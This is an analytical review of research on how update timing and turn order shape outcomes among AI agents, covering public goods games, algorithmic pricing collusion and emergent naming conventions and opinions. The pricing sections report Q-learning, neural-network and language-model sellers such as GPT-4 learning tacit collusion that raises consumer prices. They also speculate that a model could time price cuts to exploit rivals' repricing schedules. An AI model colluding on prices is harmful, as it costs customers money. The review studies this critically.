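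The agents acted one after another but did not learn what earlier players had given, so they had the same information as in a simultaneous game. In another condition, they contributed in the main room, where everyone could hear them. On average, the agents gave about 35 per cent of their money when contributions were hidden and 60 per cent when others could hear. In experiments with people, making contributions visible raised them by only 6 per cent.

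Two effects may have contributed to the 25-point gap. Later players could respond to what they heard, and all four players had an audience. Alice heard no contributions before making her own, so a rise in her contribution would have to come from the audience or from a hope that others would follow her example. The moderator could separate the effects by announcing each player's contribution by name only after everyone had contributed, so that players would still have an audience but could not respond to earlier contributions.

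The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.016 suggests. Sreedhar and colleagues ran five games per condition, but their p-value matches a test that treats all 40 contributions as independent. Players who overhear each other may influence each other's choices, so it is safer to analyze whole games.

The fixed order also complicates the priming experiments, in which agents read text intended to influence their behaviour. Alice and Bob read sentences about unity and contributed about 65 per cent. Casey and David read sentences about profit and making deals and contributed about 30 per cent. The sentences probably explain most of the difference, especially if the contributions were hidden, but the agents also knew their place in the order, which may have affected how much they gave. Swapping the sentences between the pairs in half of the games would separate the two effects.

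### A public goods game built around turn order

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, built a question-answering system on sequential play. Three small language models work on a question in turn, and the last model's answer becomes the group's answer. Each model sees either the previous model's output or all earlier outputs. The researchers trained the models with rewards meant to stop them from leaving the work to others.

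A model's contribution, c, is the quality of its output. In the form used in the paper's proofs, model i receives

R_i = −cost(c_i) + γ(c_{i−1}/B)c_i + (ρ/n)S − P, where the penalty P applies only if S is below B.

Here S is the total contribution of all n models, and B is the total needed for success. The γ term is a bonus that grows with the previous model's contribution, and the ρ term is an equal share of the group's reward. The first model has no predecessor, so it gets no bonus.

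Liang and colleagues calculate an example with three players, contributions between 0 and 1, γ = 1.5, ρ = 1.8, B = 1 and P = 0.5. In equilibrium, each player does the best it can given how later players will respond, and the contributions are 0.267, 1 and 1.

These numbers follow if each unit of contribution costs 1, as in the paper's welfare calculation. For each unit it contributes, a player gets back 0.6 as its share of the group reward, plus 1.5 times the previous player's contribution, so contributing more is worthwhile once the previous player has given more than 0.4/1.5, or 0.267. The first player loses 0.4 on every unit it gives, so it gives just enough for the second player to contribute fully, which leads the third to do the same. Their rewards are about 1.09, 0.76 and 1.86, so the last position is by far the best.

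The example doesn't contradict the paper's general proof that every player contributes the maximum, because that proof applies only when ρ is greater than n times the highest marginal cost. In the example, that threshold is 3 and ρ is 1.8.

Liang and colleagues leave out the simultaneous case because it doesn't fit their system, but we can work it out from the same formula. If all three players choose at once, the first can't encourage the second by contributing. In every equilibrium without randomized choices, total contributions are exactly 1, just enough to avoid the penalty, compared with 2.267 under sequential play. For example, the last player might contribute 1 and the others nothing. The difference comes from the players' incentives, because the order of play changes what each player gains by contributing. Economists compared sequential and simultaneous contributions by people in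 a 2010 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite.

The equilibrium contributions come from equations, while the experiments with language models measured accuracy. The researchers tried all six orders of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Order | MMLU, sees previous output | MMLU, sees all outputs | GSM8K, sees previous output | GSM8K, sees all outputs |
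|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SmolLM, Qwen | 78 | 72 | 93 | 96 |
| SmolLM, Llama, Qwen | 75 | 69 | 95 | 93 |
| SmolLM, Qwen, Llama | 76 | 76 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen, SmolLM, Llama | 74 | 77 | 91 | 90 |
| Qwen, Llama, SmolLM | 56 | 49 | 66 | 61 |
| Llama, Qwen, SmolLM | 48 | 44 | 71 | 72 |

When models saw only the previous output, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 48 to 78 per cent, depending mostly on which model answered last. It stayed between 74 and 78 per cent when either of the larger models, Qwen or Llama, went last. SmolLM scored only 41 per cent by itself, even with worked examples in the prompt. Swapping the first two models changed accuracy by 3 points when Qwen went last, 2 points when Llama did and 8 points when SmolLM did.

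Low accuracy also doesn't show that a model failed to cooperate. SmolLM may have been cooperating as well as its training allowed when it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

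## Does collusion between pricing agents depend on when prices are updated?

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, typically because each expects that if it cuts its price, the others will cut theirs. Economists have found that pricing software can learn to collude this way in simulated markets without being instructed to. In most of these simulations, all sellers set their prices at the same time. Real shops usually change prices at different times, and the finding may depend on this timing.

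### Measuring collusion

Studies compare simulated prices with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. At the monopoly price, the sellers' combined profit is as high as possible. If π is the sellers' average profit, and π_N and π_M are the profits per seller at the competitive and monopoly prices, then

collusion index = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N).

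Several of the studies below use the same market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make, and some customers buy from neither. Each seller earns 0.223 at the competitive price of about 1.47 and 0.337 at the monopoly price of about 1.93. If both charge 1.70, each earns about 0.304, so the index is 0.081/0.114, or 0.71. Some studies use prices instead of profits in the formula, which gives 0.50 for the same outcome because 1.70 is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

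### Simultaneous and alternating prices

The best-known simulation, which Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020, used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimated values for each price it could charge. It usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one. It then adjusts the value of the price it charged based on the profit. The simulated sellers set prices simultaneously and could respond to past prices. After long training, they kept prices high and punished price cuts with temporary cuts of their own.

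Timo Klein's 2021 study also found collusion when two sellers took turns setting prices in a market with linear demand, according to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Each seller responded to its rival's current price. Another review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), suggests that sequential pricing may be a better model of fast AI systems than simultaneous pricing.

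Collusion therefore doesn't require sellers to move simultaneously. But Calvano and Klein used different markets, so we can't tell from their results how much timing matters. Both schedules are also perfectly regular, with each seller moving once for every move by its rival. Later work has often kept one of these schedules. For example, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) replaced Q-learning with neural networks but kept simultaneous pricing and left sequential pricing to future research.

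### Sellers on random clocks

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) varies how often two Q-learning sellers reprice simultaneously. Each seller has its own Poisson clock, and whenever one seller's clock triggers a price update, the other reprices at the same moment with probability q. The sellers always reprice together when q is 1 and practically never do when q is 0.

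In a real market, q would be high if each seller's software monitored the rival's website and repriced whenever the rival did. It would also be high if surges in demand usually prompted both sellers to reprice, or if an online platform processed their price changes together.

The researchers tested three kinds of learner:

- Memoryless learners keep one value for each price and ignore all past prices.
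- Average-price learners take into account their own last price and the rival's average price since they last repriced.
- Current-price learners take into account their own last price and the price the rival is charging now.

When q is 1, average-price and current-price learners are identical, because the rival's price never changes between a seller's own updates. Any difference between them at lower values of q must come from what they observe. Run lengths also varied with q, so that each learner repriced the same number of times on average.

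| Learner | Always reprice together (q = 1) | Reprice independently (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Collusion, if exploration is low | Close to competitive |
| Average-price | Collusion, with punishment of price cuts | Hardly any punishment, profits barely above those from random pricing |
| Current-price | Collusion, with punishment of price cuts | Collusion remains strong, with punishment of price cuts |

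### Why memoryless learners have to move together

Memoryless learners can't punish a price cut, because they keep no record of past prices. They can still end up charging high prices, an outcome some economists call spurious collusion. Conjeaud and colleagues explain how this works in a market with only two prices, where the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma and cooperating means charging the high price.

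With the payoffs given earlier, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose each seller considers only current profit and keeps an estimate of what each price earns, updating it by giving the new profit a weight of 0.1 and the old estimate a weight of 0.9. Both are charging the low price, which each estimates at 2.05, compared with 2 for the high price. After both earn 1, each seller's estimate for the low price falls to 0.9 × 2.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.945, so the high price now has the higher estimate.

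If the agents reprice together, both switch to the high price and earn 3. The value of the high price rises to 2.1, and they keep choosing it. Eventually one agent tries the low price often enough to discover that it earns 5. The other then earns nothing from the high price and switches too. Both earn 1 again, the value of the low price falls, and the cycle restarts.

If they reprice separately, seller 1 switches to the high price alone. Suppose it does so halfway between two of seller 2's updates. By the second update, seller 2's low price has earned 1 for half the interval and 5 for the other half, or 3 on average. Seller 1's increase has therefore raised seller 2's value for the low price, to 2.145, and seller 2 keeps charging it. Seller 1 earns nothing at the high price. After a full interval without profit, its value for that price falls to 1.8 and it returns to the low one.

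The researchers tested this explanation by changing the schedule in the middle of a run. Two memoryless learners first made 100,000 synchronous updates, alternating between phases of high and low prices. After the researchers switched q from 1 to 0, the estimated values declined steadily, and the sellers ended up charging the low price most of the time.

This design is strong because the learners had the same experience and estimates just before and just after the switch. The paper shows only one representative run, with a high exploration rate to speed up the cycles. But the broader result comes from 100 runs for each combination of q and exploration rate, in a market with 20 possible prices. When q was 0, the collusion index was comparable to that of the competitive outcome.

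### Average prices and current prices

Learners that respond to their rival's prices can punish price cuts only if they notice them. Suppose a rival charges the monopoly price of 1.93 for the first 80 per cent of the interval between a seller's updates, then cuts to 1.47. A current-price learner sees 1.47 and can respond to the full cut. An average-price learner sees about 1.83 and can't distinguish the cut from a constant price of 1.83. This makes it hard to learn a punishment proportionate to the cut, or to recognize when the rival has returned to the high price.

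Random timing hardly changes a seller's average gain from undercutting a rival that can see current prices. When both charge the monopoly price, a seller that cuts to about 1.66 raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 until the rival responds. If both reprice together once a day, the response takes exactly one day. If each reprices at random, once a day on average, the expected wait is also one day, because in a Poisson process it doesn't depend on when the rival last repriced. This may be why collusion survives random timing when the learners can see current prices.

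A high index doesn't prove that sellers punish price cuts. In this experiment, learners chose from 15 prices between about 1.37 and 2.03, and an index above zero does not necessarily indicate collusion.

Prices drawn at random from that range would give an index of about 0.4. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore also forced one seller to cut its price after training and used an automatic method to check whether both sellers' reactions differed from those of untrained learners. As q fell, the reactions of average-price learners became hard to tell apart from those of untrained learners, while those of current-price learners remained distinct. These results come from ten runs at each value of q, with two sellers that reprice equally often.

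### Petrol prices in Australia and Germany

Governments sometimes set the schedule. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch law has required petrol stations to update their prices simultaneously, once a day. Germany also introduced a scheme to make petrol prices more transparent, but it lets stations change them at any time. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, the Australian rule's effect has long been debated, but most academic studies link it to higher prices and tacit collusion. They say the German scheme made the market more competitive.

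This fits the simulations but is weak evidence about synchrony, because the Australian rule also limits how often prices can change and the two markets differ in many other ways. Separate timing did not fully protect German drivers either. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) cites evidence that margins rose by up to 38 per cent when German stations appeared to adopt pricing algorithms. The simulations with current-price learners suggest one possible reason, which is that software that can see rivals' current prices may collude without synchronized updates.

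Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that platforms could publish rivals' average prices over a period instead of their current ones. That would make price cuts harder for software to detect, but it would also give customers less useful information unless they could still see current prices.

### Sellers that use neural networks

*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (Murthy and Pandey, 2026) tests sellers that use neural networks and can choose any price within a range, not just those on a short list. The market is the same as Calvano's except that costs and prices are lower by 1. The study measures collusion by prices, not profits.

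When the sellers repriced at the same time, the price-based index averaged 0.69. When each repriced on an independent Poisson clock, it fell to 0.36, a drop of 48 per cent. When sellers also saw the rival's price with a delay of one time unit, it fell to 0.28. If both sellers had constantly charged the average price from each of the first two conditions, the profit-based index would have fallen from about 0.88 to 0.54, or 39 per cent. The drop is large on either index, but its size depends on which one a study uses.

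The synchronous sellers also repriced every half unit of time, twice as often on average as those on random clocks. When the study had sellers on random clocks reprice twice per unit, their index was 0.40, still 42 per cent below the synchronous result. The number of updates therefore explains little of the drop.

Each main condition had only five runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop from 0.69 to 0.36 is 0.14 to 0.53. The index rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.30, when the delay increased from one unit to two. Murthy and Pandey suggest that very old information may change the sellers' strategy, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. When sellers repriced twice per unit, the index kept falling as the delay grew.

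In another condition, sellers repriced five times per unit on average. The learning process broke down in two of the five runs, where prices spiralled above the monopoly level. The other three runs had an index of about 0.35. The two failed runs raised the average index to 1.03, close to the value for perfect collusion, so the average is not evidence that frequent repricing restores collusion.

Murthy and Pandey's main result seems to conflict with that of Conjeaud and colleagues. Without a delay, the neural-network sellers could see the rival's current price, yet asynchrony still cut their index by nearly half. One possible reason is that they had less training. Each neural-network seller on a random clock repriced about 18,000 times, compared with a million times for each Q-learner. Murthy and Pandey acknowledge that longer training might let their sellers discover collusive strategies.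 They also didn't force price cuts to see whether rivals would punish them, so it is less certain that their synchronous sellers had learned to do so.

In both studies, all sellers could update their prices equally often. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Brown and MacKay in which differences in how often sellers could adjust prices could raise those prices. Having sellers update at separate times may therefore help customers less when one seller reprices every minute and another once a week.

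### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Asker and colleagues use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" to describe what a seller learns, not when it acts. In both of their conditions, sellers set prices at the same time. Their finding that prices are much higher under asynchronous than synchronous updating therefore only appears to contradict the results above.

Suppose a seller charges 7 dollars and its rival charges 8. In what Asker and colleagues call asynchronous learning, the seller updates only its estimate for 7 dollars, the price it charged. In synchronous learning, it also works out what it would have earned at every other price, such as 6 dollars, and updates those estimates too.

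In the basic market, two memoryless sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, and the monopoly price is 10. With asynchronous learning, the median price across 100 runs settled at 8.34. With synchronous learning, every run settled at 2.13, a competitive price in this market. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that synchronous updating, in the same sense of the term, prevents collusion.

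The table combines the two distinctions for memoryless learners.

| | Learns only about the price it charged | Learns about every price |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers reprice together | High prices | Competitive prices |
| Sellers reprice separately | Close to competitive prices | Not tested in these studies |

Spurious collusion thus needs learning that is asynchronous in Asker's sense and timing that is synchronous in the sense used here. In the two-price example, the estimated value of the high price stays at 2 while both sellers charge the low one, because neither learns anything about a price it isn't charging. If they did, each would learn that the high price earns nothing against a low-priced rival, and neither would switch back to it.

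### Language model sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's market. In each of 300 periods, two sellers set prices simultaneously and then saw both prices. Each seller's prompt listed the last 100 periods and included notes the model had written to itself. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both of the prompts tested, and one prompt brought profits close to the monopoly level. When the researchers replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, that seller charged more. The results held with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and with changes to demand, but the main experiments all used simultaneous pricing.

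Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether collusion survives differences between sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their theoretical model assumes that sellers set prices simultaneously in each period, and their experiments use a repeated pricing game with DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers, whose prompts told them to maximize long-run profit, charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price. In Calvano's market, where the monopoly price is 31 per cent above the competitive price, that difference would be about 0.7 on the price-based index.

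The increase fell to 10 per cent when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to the rival's past prices. With five patient sellers, it was 3 per cent. Keppo and colleagues mention that real sellers update prices at different frequencies, but their reported comparisons vary patience, data, algorithms, model size and the number of sellers, not how often sellers update prices.

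*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the schedule. In the main setup, Gemini 3 Flash chooses a price every period after reading a detailed history that includes the rival's prices. In another, the model is consulted only every 50 periods. It reads a summary without the rival's prices and assigns a probability to each possible price, and the program draws a price from these probabilities every period.

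In Calvano's market, prices were close to the monopoly level in the first setup, but the price-based index was only 0.13 in the second. Hiding the rival's prices or summarizing the history roughly halved the index, while changing only the output format left prices high. The main comparisons change the interval between decisions along with the other features, so they can't isolate its effect. Both sellers still post prices simultaneously in every period. Bichler and colleagues list asynchronous updates among the features of real markets that their experiments leave out.

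None of these studies compares language models that reprice simultaneously with ones that reprice separately. Such a comparison would need to use the same model under both schedules, because different models set very different prices even under the same schedule. In the three-seller market of *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly the monopoly price within 20 rounds, while Llama 3.1 8B ended up pricing below cost.

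### What the learning results can predict

The explanation for memoryless learners doesn't apply to these language model sellers. Their prompts include past prices and profits, and they don't choose from a table of estimated values, so there is no reason to expect their collusion to disappear as soon as they update prices at different times.

The findings about information are a better guide. Average-price learners lost track of price cuts when they repriced separately, and language model sellers charged less when they saw summaries or couldn't see the rival's prices. Collusion between language models may therefore be more likely to persist when sellers reprice separately if each prompt includes the rival's current price. But hiding prices doesn't reliably prevent collusion. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a seller that couldn't see its rival's prices inferred from its own sales that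 high prices were profitable, and prices stayed well above the competitive level.

We can't predict from the learning results how large the effect would be in language models. Q-learners have to discover collusion by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of updates, and irregular timing can disrupt that process. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of price wars, so the model may try to avoid one from the first period, which leaves less learning for irregular timing to disrupt.

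Updating prices at different times could even lead to higher prices. A seller that sees its rival's increase before choosing its own price can follow at once. When both sellers set prices simultaneously, the rival has to charge more alone for at least one period. Keppo and colleagues found that a larger model tended to lead on price and a smaller one to follow. This pattern might form more easily if the follower always moved second.

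A language model could also exploit the update schedule if its prompt described it. Conjeaud and colleagues quote advice from the repricing company Repricer.com to schedule aggressive price moves outside competitors' business hours. The Q-learners in their study have no information about the time of day, but a language model given its rival's repricing times could cut its price when the rival would take longest to respond.

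In repeated auctions, by contrast, the rules often require simultaneous decisions. Fish and colleagues report similar results for language models in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If the real auction collects sealed bids by a common deadline, a synchronous update is the right schedule for simulating it.

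## Do norms and shared opinions depend on who is activated when?

When a group only has to agree on a word, any word will do, whereas a seller in a pricing game earns more at some prices than at others. Payoffs therefore don't determine which word the group adopts. The schedule might determine it, even if the group would reach agreement under almost any schedule.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how a group without a leader comes to share a word. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly draws two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker picks a word from its vocabulary, or invents one if it has none. If the hearer already knows the word, both agents forget all their other words. If not, the hearer adds it to its vocabulary. No agent tries to bring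 the whole group into agreement, but eventually all the agents use the same word.

The order of speaking affects which word the agents settle on. If two agents each start with their own word and the program picks the speaker at random each time, the first speaker's word wins with probability 7/8. If they take turns, the probability is 3/4, because the other agent always gets the next chance to propose its own word. If the same agent always speaks, its word always wins. The two agents end up agreeing in all three cases.

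When speakers are chosen at random in a large group, any advantage an agent's word has in one run evens out over many runs, so every word has the same chance of becoming the norm. A fixed list of speakers would give some agents' words a lasting advantage, much as a fixed turn order does in other models.

### The language model version

Ashery and colleagues replaced the rule-based agents with language models. At each time step, the program draws two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points earned.

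Populations reached consensus with all four models tested. Those using Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a shared name by about round 15, while those using the older Llama 2 70B took longer. Consensus also emerged with 200 agents and with all 26 letters as possible names. Larger groups needed a similar number of rounds to smaller ones, with rounds scaled to population size to make the groups comparable.

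The researchers varied the population size, the number of names and the wording of the prompt. They also shuffled the list of names for every agent at every interaction, which removed any lasting effect of display order. They didn't vary the rest of the schedule:

- The program always drew pairs at random, with the same chance for every agent.
- Both agents always chose at the same time.
- Both agents always recorded the result before either of them acted again.

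The prompt also didn't match the schedule the program used. It described 100 rounds between the agent and "Player 2" and didn't mention a population, so each agent read the choices of up to five different partners as the history of a single opponent.

The success rate of the language model populations rose in much the same way as in the rule-based naming game, which has a speaker and a hearer rather than two agents choosing at once. This is some evidence that consensus doesn't depend on simultaneous choice. But the two versions also differ in what agents remember, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

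### Why simultaneous choice needs memory

In a simpler version with only two names, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 responds to each possible history. It repeated the successful name 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch.

So after a mismatch, the two agents usually swap names, like the two copying agents described at the start. If they met again straight away, they would match only about 5 per cent of the time.

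Random pairing doesn't solve this problem. If every agent switched after every mismatch and never after a match, each mismatch would turn one Q into an M and one M into a Q. The number of agents favouring each name would never change, and the group could never reach consensus.

Memory breaks the deadlock because an agent that has seen two mismatches in a row switches less predictably. The measured probabilities imply that two agents that have swapped names once would match at their third meeting about 53 per cent of the time, usually on M.

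Memory length can determine which name a population settles on. After a mismatch, the agent that played M switches to Q 99.5 per cent of the time, while the agent that played Q switches to M 95.1 per cent of the time, so each mismatch slightly favours Q. If agents could see only their latest interaction and kept responding at these rates, a large population would slowly settle at about 94 per cent Q. With five interactions in memory, the actual populations settled on M in all 40 runs.

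### What if one agent chose first?

If the second agent in each pair could see the first agent's choice, it could earn 100 points by copying it. Nearly every interaction would then succeed, even before the population shared a name. Ashery and colleagues use the success rate as their main sign of a convention, so a sequential version would need a different measure, such as the share of agents that choose the most common name when they go first.

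A sequential version would probably still reach consensus, but population size might matter much more. If the second agent always copied the first and kept that name until it had to copy a different one, a group of 24 that started evenly split between two names would need about 31 interactions per agent on average to reach consensus. A group of 200 would need about 275. Under simultaneous choice, the larger groups reached consensus about as fast as the smaller ones.

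Real language model agents would probably do better than this calculation suggests. An agent that goes first could choose the most common name in its memory instead of the latest one, which would help the majority name spread. The prediction would be easy to test, but experimenters would have to remove the statement in the prompt that agents choose simultaneously.

### Unequal turns and collective bias

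When agents first chose between Q and M, with nothing in memory, none of the four models significantly preferred either name. Populations of these agents still tended to settle on M, in all 40 runs for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 for Llama 2 and 26 for Claude. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only once agents interact. The evidence is weaker for Claude, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

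Random pairing may strengthen this bias. For Llama 3.1, the chance of choosing M is 50.8 per cent in an agent's first interaction, 48.7 per cent in its second and 56.3 per cent in its third. These figures assume that both agents in a pair have had the same number of interactions. In the actual runs, some agents meet partners with more experience, who are more likely to favour M, so Ashery and colleagues consider the figures a conservative estimate.

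Agents' experience varies widely early in a run. By the time 24 agents have averaged two interactions each, about three have had none. The program could instead shuffle the agents into 12 pairs each round, so that everyone acts exactly once per round. The order in which the program ran the pairs wouldn't matter, because no agent would be in more than one.

Equal turns would probably slow the drift towards M, since no agent would meet a more experienced partner. They probably wouldn't reverse it, because a preference for M appears by the third interaction even when partners are equally experienced.

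### How many activists does it take?

Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents, which always use the other name, are needed to overturn an established convention. In these tests, "strong" means M and "weak" means Q.

| Model | Population | To overturn the strong name | To overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
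| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

Llama 3.1 needed no committed agents to abandon the weak name, because the population switched to the strong one by itself.

These thresholds are expressed as numbers of committed agents, but an ordinary agent experiences how often it meets one. With five committed agents among 24, an ordinary agent meets one in about 22 per cent of its interactions. Two committed agents would produce the same rate if the program drew them three times as often as the others. People who campaign for a cause on social media may well post more than average, so a threshold measured with equally active agents could overstate the number of activists needed.

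For three of the models, the measured threshold also depends on the time limit, because it is the smallest group that succeeded within 30 rounds. A schedule that slows the spread of a name could raise this threshold, even if a smaller group would eventually have succeeded.

### Opinions that change in lockstep

An opinion differs from a name because agents may have their own reasons for holding it. The main experiments in *Physics of Agents* used 9,600 communities of 32 agents, and further tests brought the total to over 10,000 communities. Each community discussed either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement that agents could accept or reject. Agents had different personas for the political discussions and different solved example problems for the maths discussions.

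A network determined which agents exchanged messages. Each connection was either friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt grouped messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source. All agents updated simultaneously in each of eight rounds. At each update, the program asked the model the same question five times and used the majority answer as the agent's current position.

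Agents generally began with weak opinions and became more certain. Communities moved towards consensus, and on maths problems the majority was more likely to be correct at the end than at the beginning. On political statements, the share of communities with a right-leaning majority rose from 75 to 96 per cent with Gemma, from 52 to 67 per cent with Qwen and from 30 to 37 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed near 53 per cent with Llama.

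However, many individual agents kept changing sides. The researchers call an agent an oscillator if it switches more than twice in eight rounds. In most settings, oscillators were the second most common type, after agents that never switched. In the communities used to test predictions, GPT-4o-mini agents switched at about 37 per cent of updates on maths problems and about 25 per cent on political statements.

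Some of this switching could be a scheduling artifact. The researchers note that synchronous updating can create oscillations that a continuous version of the same system doesn't have. Such oscillations arise easily in this design because an agent's prompt includes its neighbours' latest messages but not its own last answer. Two friendly agents that disagree can therefore swap positions, just as the copying agents do.

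One network was a square grid with only friendly connections, where lockstep updating can produce the flipping checkerboard mentioned earlier. The researchers also used a triangular grid, which can't form this pattern because some neighbours would have to share a colour. If lockstep updating causes much of the switching, oscillators should be more common on the square grid.

### One law, different outcomes

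The researchers fitted a rule from physics to these data. In its simplest form, the chance that an agent takes a position depends on its own leaning and on its neighbours' positions, where friendly neighbours attract and unfriendly ones repel. They also derived a version for agents that update at random times:

new opinion = (1 − ε) × old opinion + ε × tanh(social influence + own leaning).

Opinions here are averages between −1 and 1, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result in that range. ε is the share of agents that update in a step, so when ε is 1, every agent updates at every step.

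This equation implies that two friendly agents with no leaning of their own can keep swapping opinions forever only if β, the strength of their influence on each other, is greater than 2/ε − 1. Under synchronous updating, any β above 1 is enough. If agents update at random times, once every two steps on average, ε is about 0.39 and β has to be above roughly 4.1. With β at 2, for example, the swapping can continue forever under the synchronous schedule but dies out under the random one.

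The states in which opinions no longer change are the same for every value of ε, but two simulations that follow the same law can still differ in whether they settle into one. The outcomes may therefore change under a new schedule even if the law still fits.

### The asynchronous rerun

The researchers ran the asynchronous version only with GPT-4o-mini and the random networks. In that version, each agent updated four times on average instead of eight.

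The paper describes the results as similar, but for the rerun it reports only prediction scores, not the share of oscillators, the accuracy of majorities or the political drift. So we don't know whether fewer agents oscillated.

Even a lower share of oscillators would be hard to interpret. An agent needs at least three updates to switch more than twice, and about 24 per cent of agents in the rerun should have had fewer than three. An agent that ignored everyone and tossed a coin at each update would count as an oscillator in about 86 per cent of synchronous runs but in at most 32 per cent of asynchronous ones. Comparing switches per update would be fairer.

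The rerun also gave agents older information. Because an activated agent sent its existing answer before choosing a new one, its neighbours didn't learn the new answer until it acted again. In a long run, the answers agents read would be about four steps old on average, compared with one step in the synchronous version. Delays alone can change outcomes, as Huberman and Glance found for cooperation on a grid, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of irregular timing.

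The prediction scores are also less reassuring than they look. The table compares the fitted rule for random update times with a baseline that assumes agents never change their initial opinion. Both predict the whole run from the initial opinions, on networks the researchers had not used for fitting.

| | Synchronous: no change | Synchronous: fitted rule | Asynchronous: no change | Asynchronous: fitted rule |
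|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political statements | 71.6% | 80.3% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| Maths problems | 57.7% | 67.8% | 65.0% | 65.9% |

Under synchronous updating, the rule beat the baseline by about 9 points on political statements and about 10 on maths problems. In the rerun, its advantage was only 1.6 and 0.9 points, and it was also small on the networks used for fitting, at 2.1 and 1.0 points. The version of the rule that assumes everyone updates at every step did worse than the baseline, at 62.8 and 54.7 per cent.

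Agents kept their initial opinion somewhat more often in the rerun than in the baseline, but they had only half as many opportunities to change their minds, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of timing.

The researchers refitted the rule to the asynchronous data before testing it. The rerun therefore supports the rule's form, in which agents respond to friendly and unfriendly neighbours with some probability, but it doesn't show that the strengths of those influences stay the same when the schedule changes. A stricter test would keep the strengths estimated from the synchronous runs, change only the update rate, and check whether the rule predicts the asynchronous runs.

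### Activation rates and echo chambers

Researchers can also vary the activation rate, which is how many agents act in each round. Two studies by the same team did this in a simulated social network and reached different results. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) found no significant effect of the activation rate with GPT-5.2. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) found a significant effect in all four models tested, including GPT-5.2.

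Both simulations have 100 agents with fixed views on whether governments should regulate advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, activated agents read recent posts by their neighbours in the network, then post, repost, reply or stay silent. In the May study, each agent is active in a given round with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5.

Agents never change their views in these experiments, so the experiments measure who interacts with whom, not how opinions spread. The main measure is stance assortativity, which compares the share of interactions within the same opinion group with the share expected by chance. It is 0 if agents interact without regard to opinion and 1 if they interact only with their own group. With three equally active groups, a third of interactions would be within the same group by chance. If half of interactions were within the same group, stance assortativity would be (1/2 − 1/3)/(1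 − 1/3), or 0.25.

In the October study, changing the activation rate shifted this measure by 0.068 with GPT-5.2, 0.103 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.108 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.107 with DeepSeek. The share of interactions within the same group shifted by 3 to 7 percentage points.

These effects can be about as large as the effect of changing the social structure, even though many researchers would consider the setting that produces them a technical detail. In the May study, replacing a network that had few connections between like-minded agents with one that had somewhat more raised GPT-5.2's stance assortativity by 0.105, from 0.142 to 0.247.

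For GPT-5.2, the effect of feed size also differed between May and October. In May, increasing the feed from five posts to ten raised stance assortativity by a significant 0.030. In October, changing the feed size shifted it by only 0.001.

The October paper is a separate study from the May one and uses different statistical methods. In May, Ye and colleagues compared independent sets of 30 runs and didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. In October, Ye and colleagues paired runs that shared a random seed, which can make small differences easier to detect, and corrected for multiple comparisons, which makes it harder for any one result to count as significant.

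These changes probably don't explain the reversal. The May study had enough runs to detect a difference of 0.030 for feed size, so it should easily have detected one of 0.068 for activation, unless outcomes varied much more between runs in that comparison. Pairing runs also shouldn't shrink the feed-size effect from 0.030 to 0.001. The cause is more likely a difference in the simulation's other settings or in the version of GPT-5.2 that OpenAI was serving. The DeepSeek result is even harder to compare, because the team used DeepSeek V3.2 in May and V4 Flash for the echo chambers in October.

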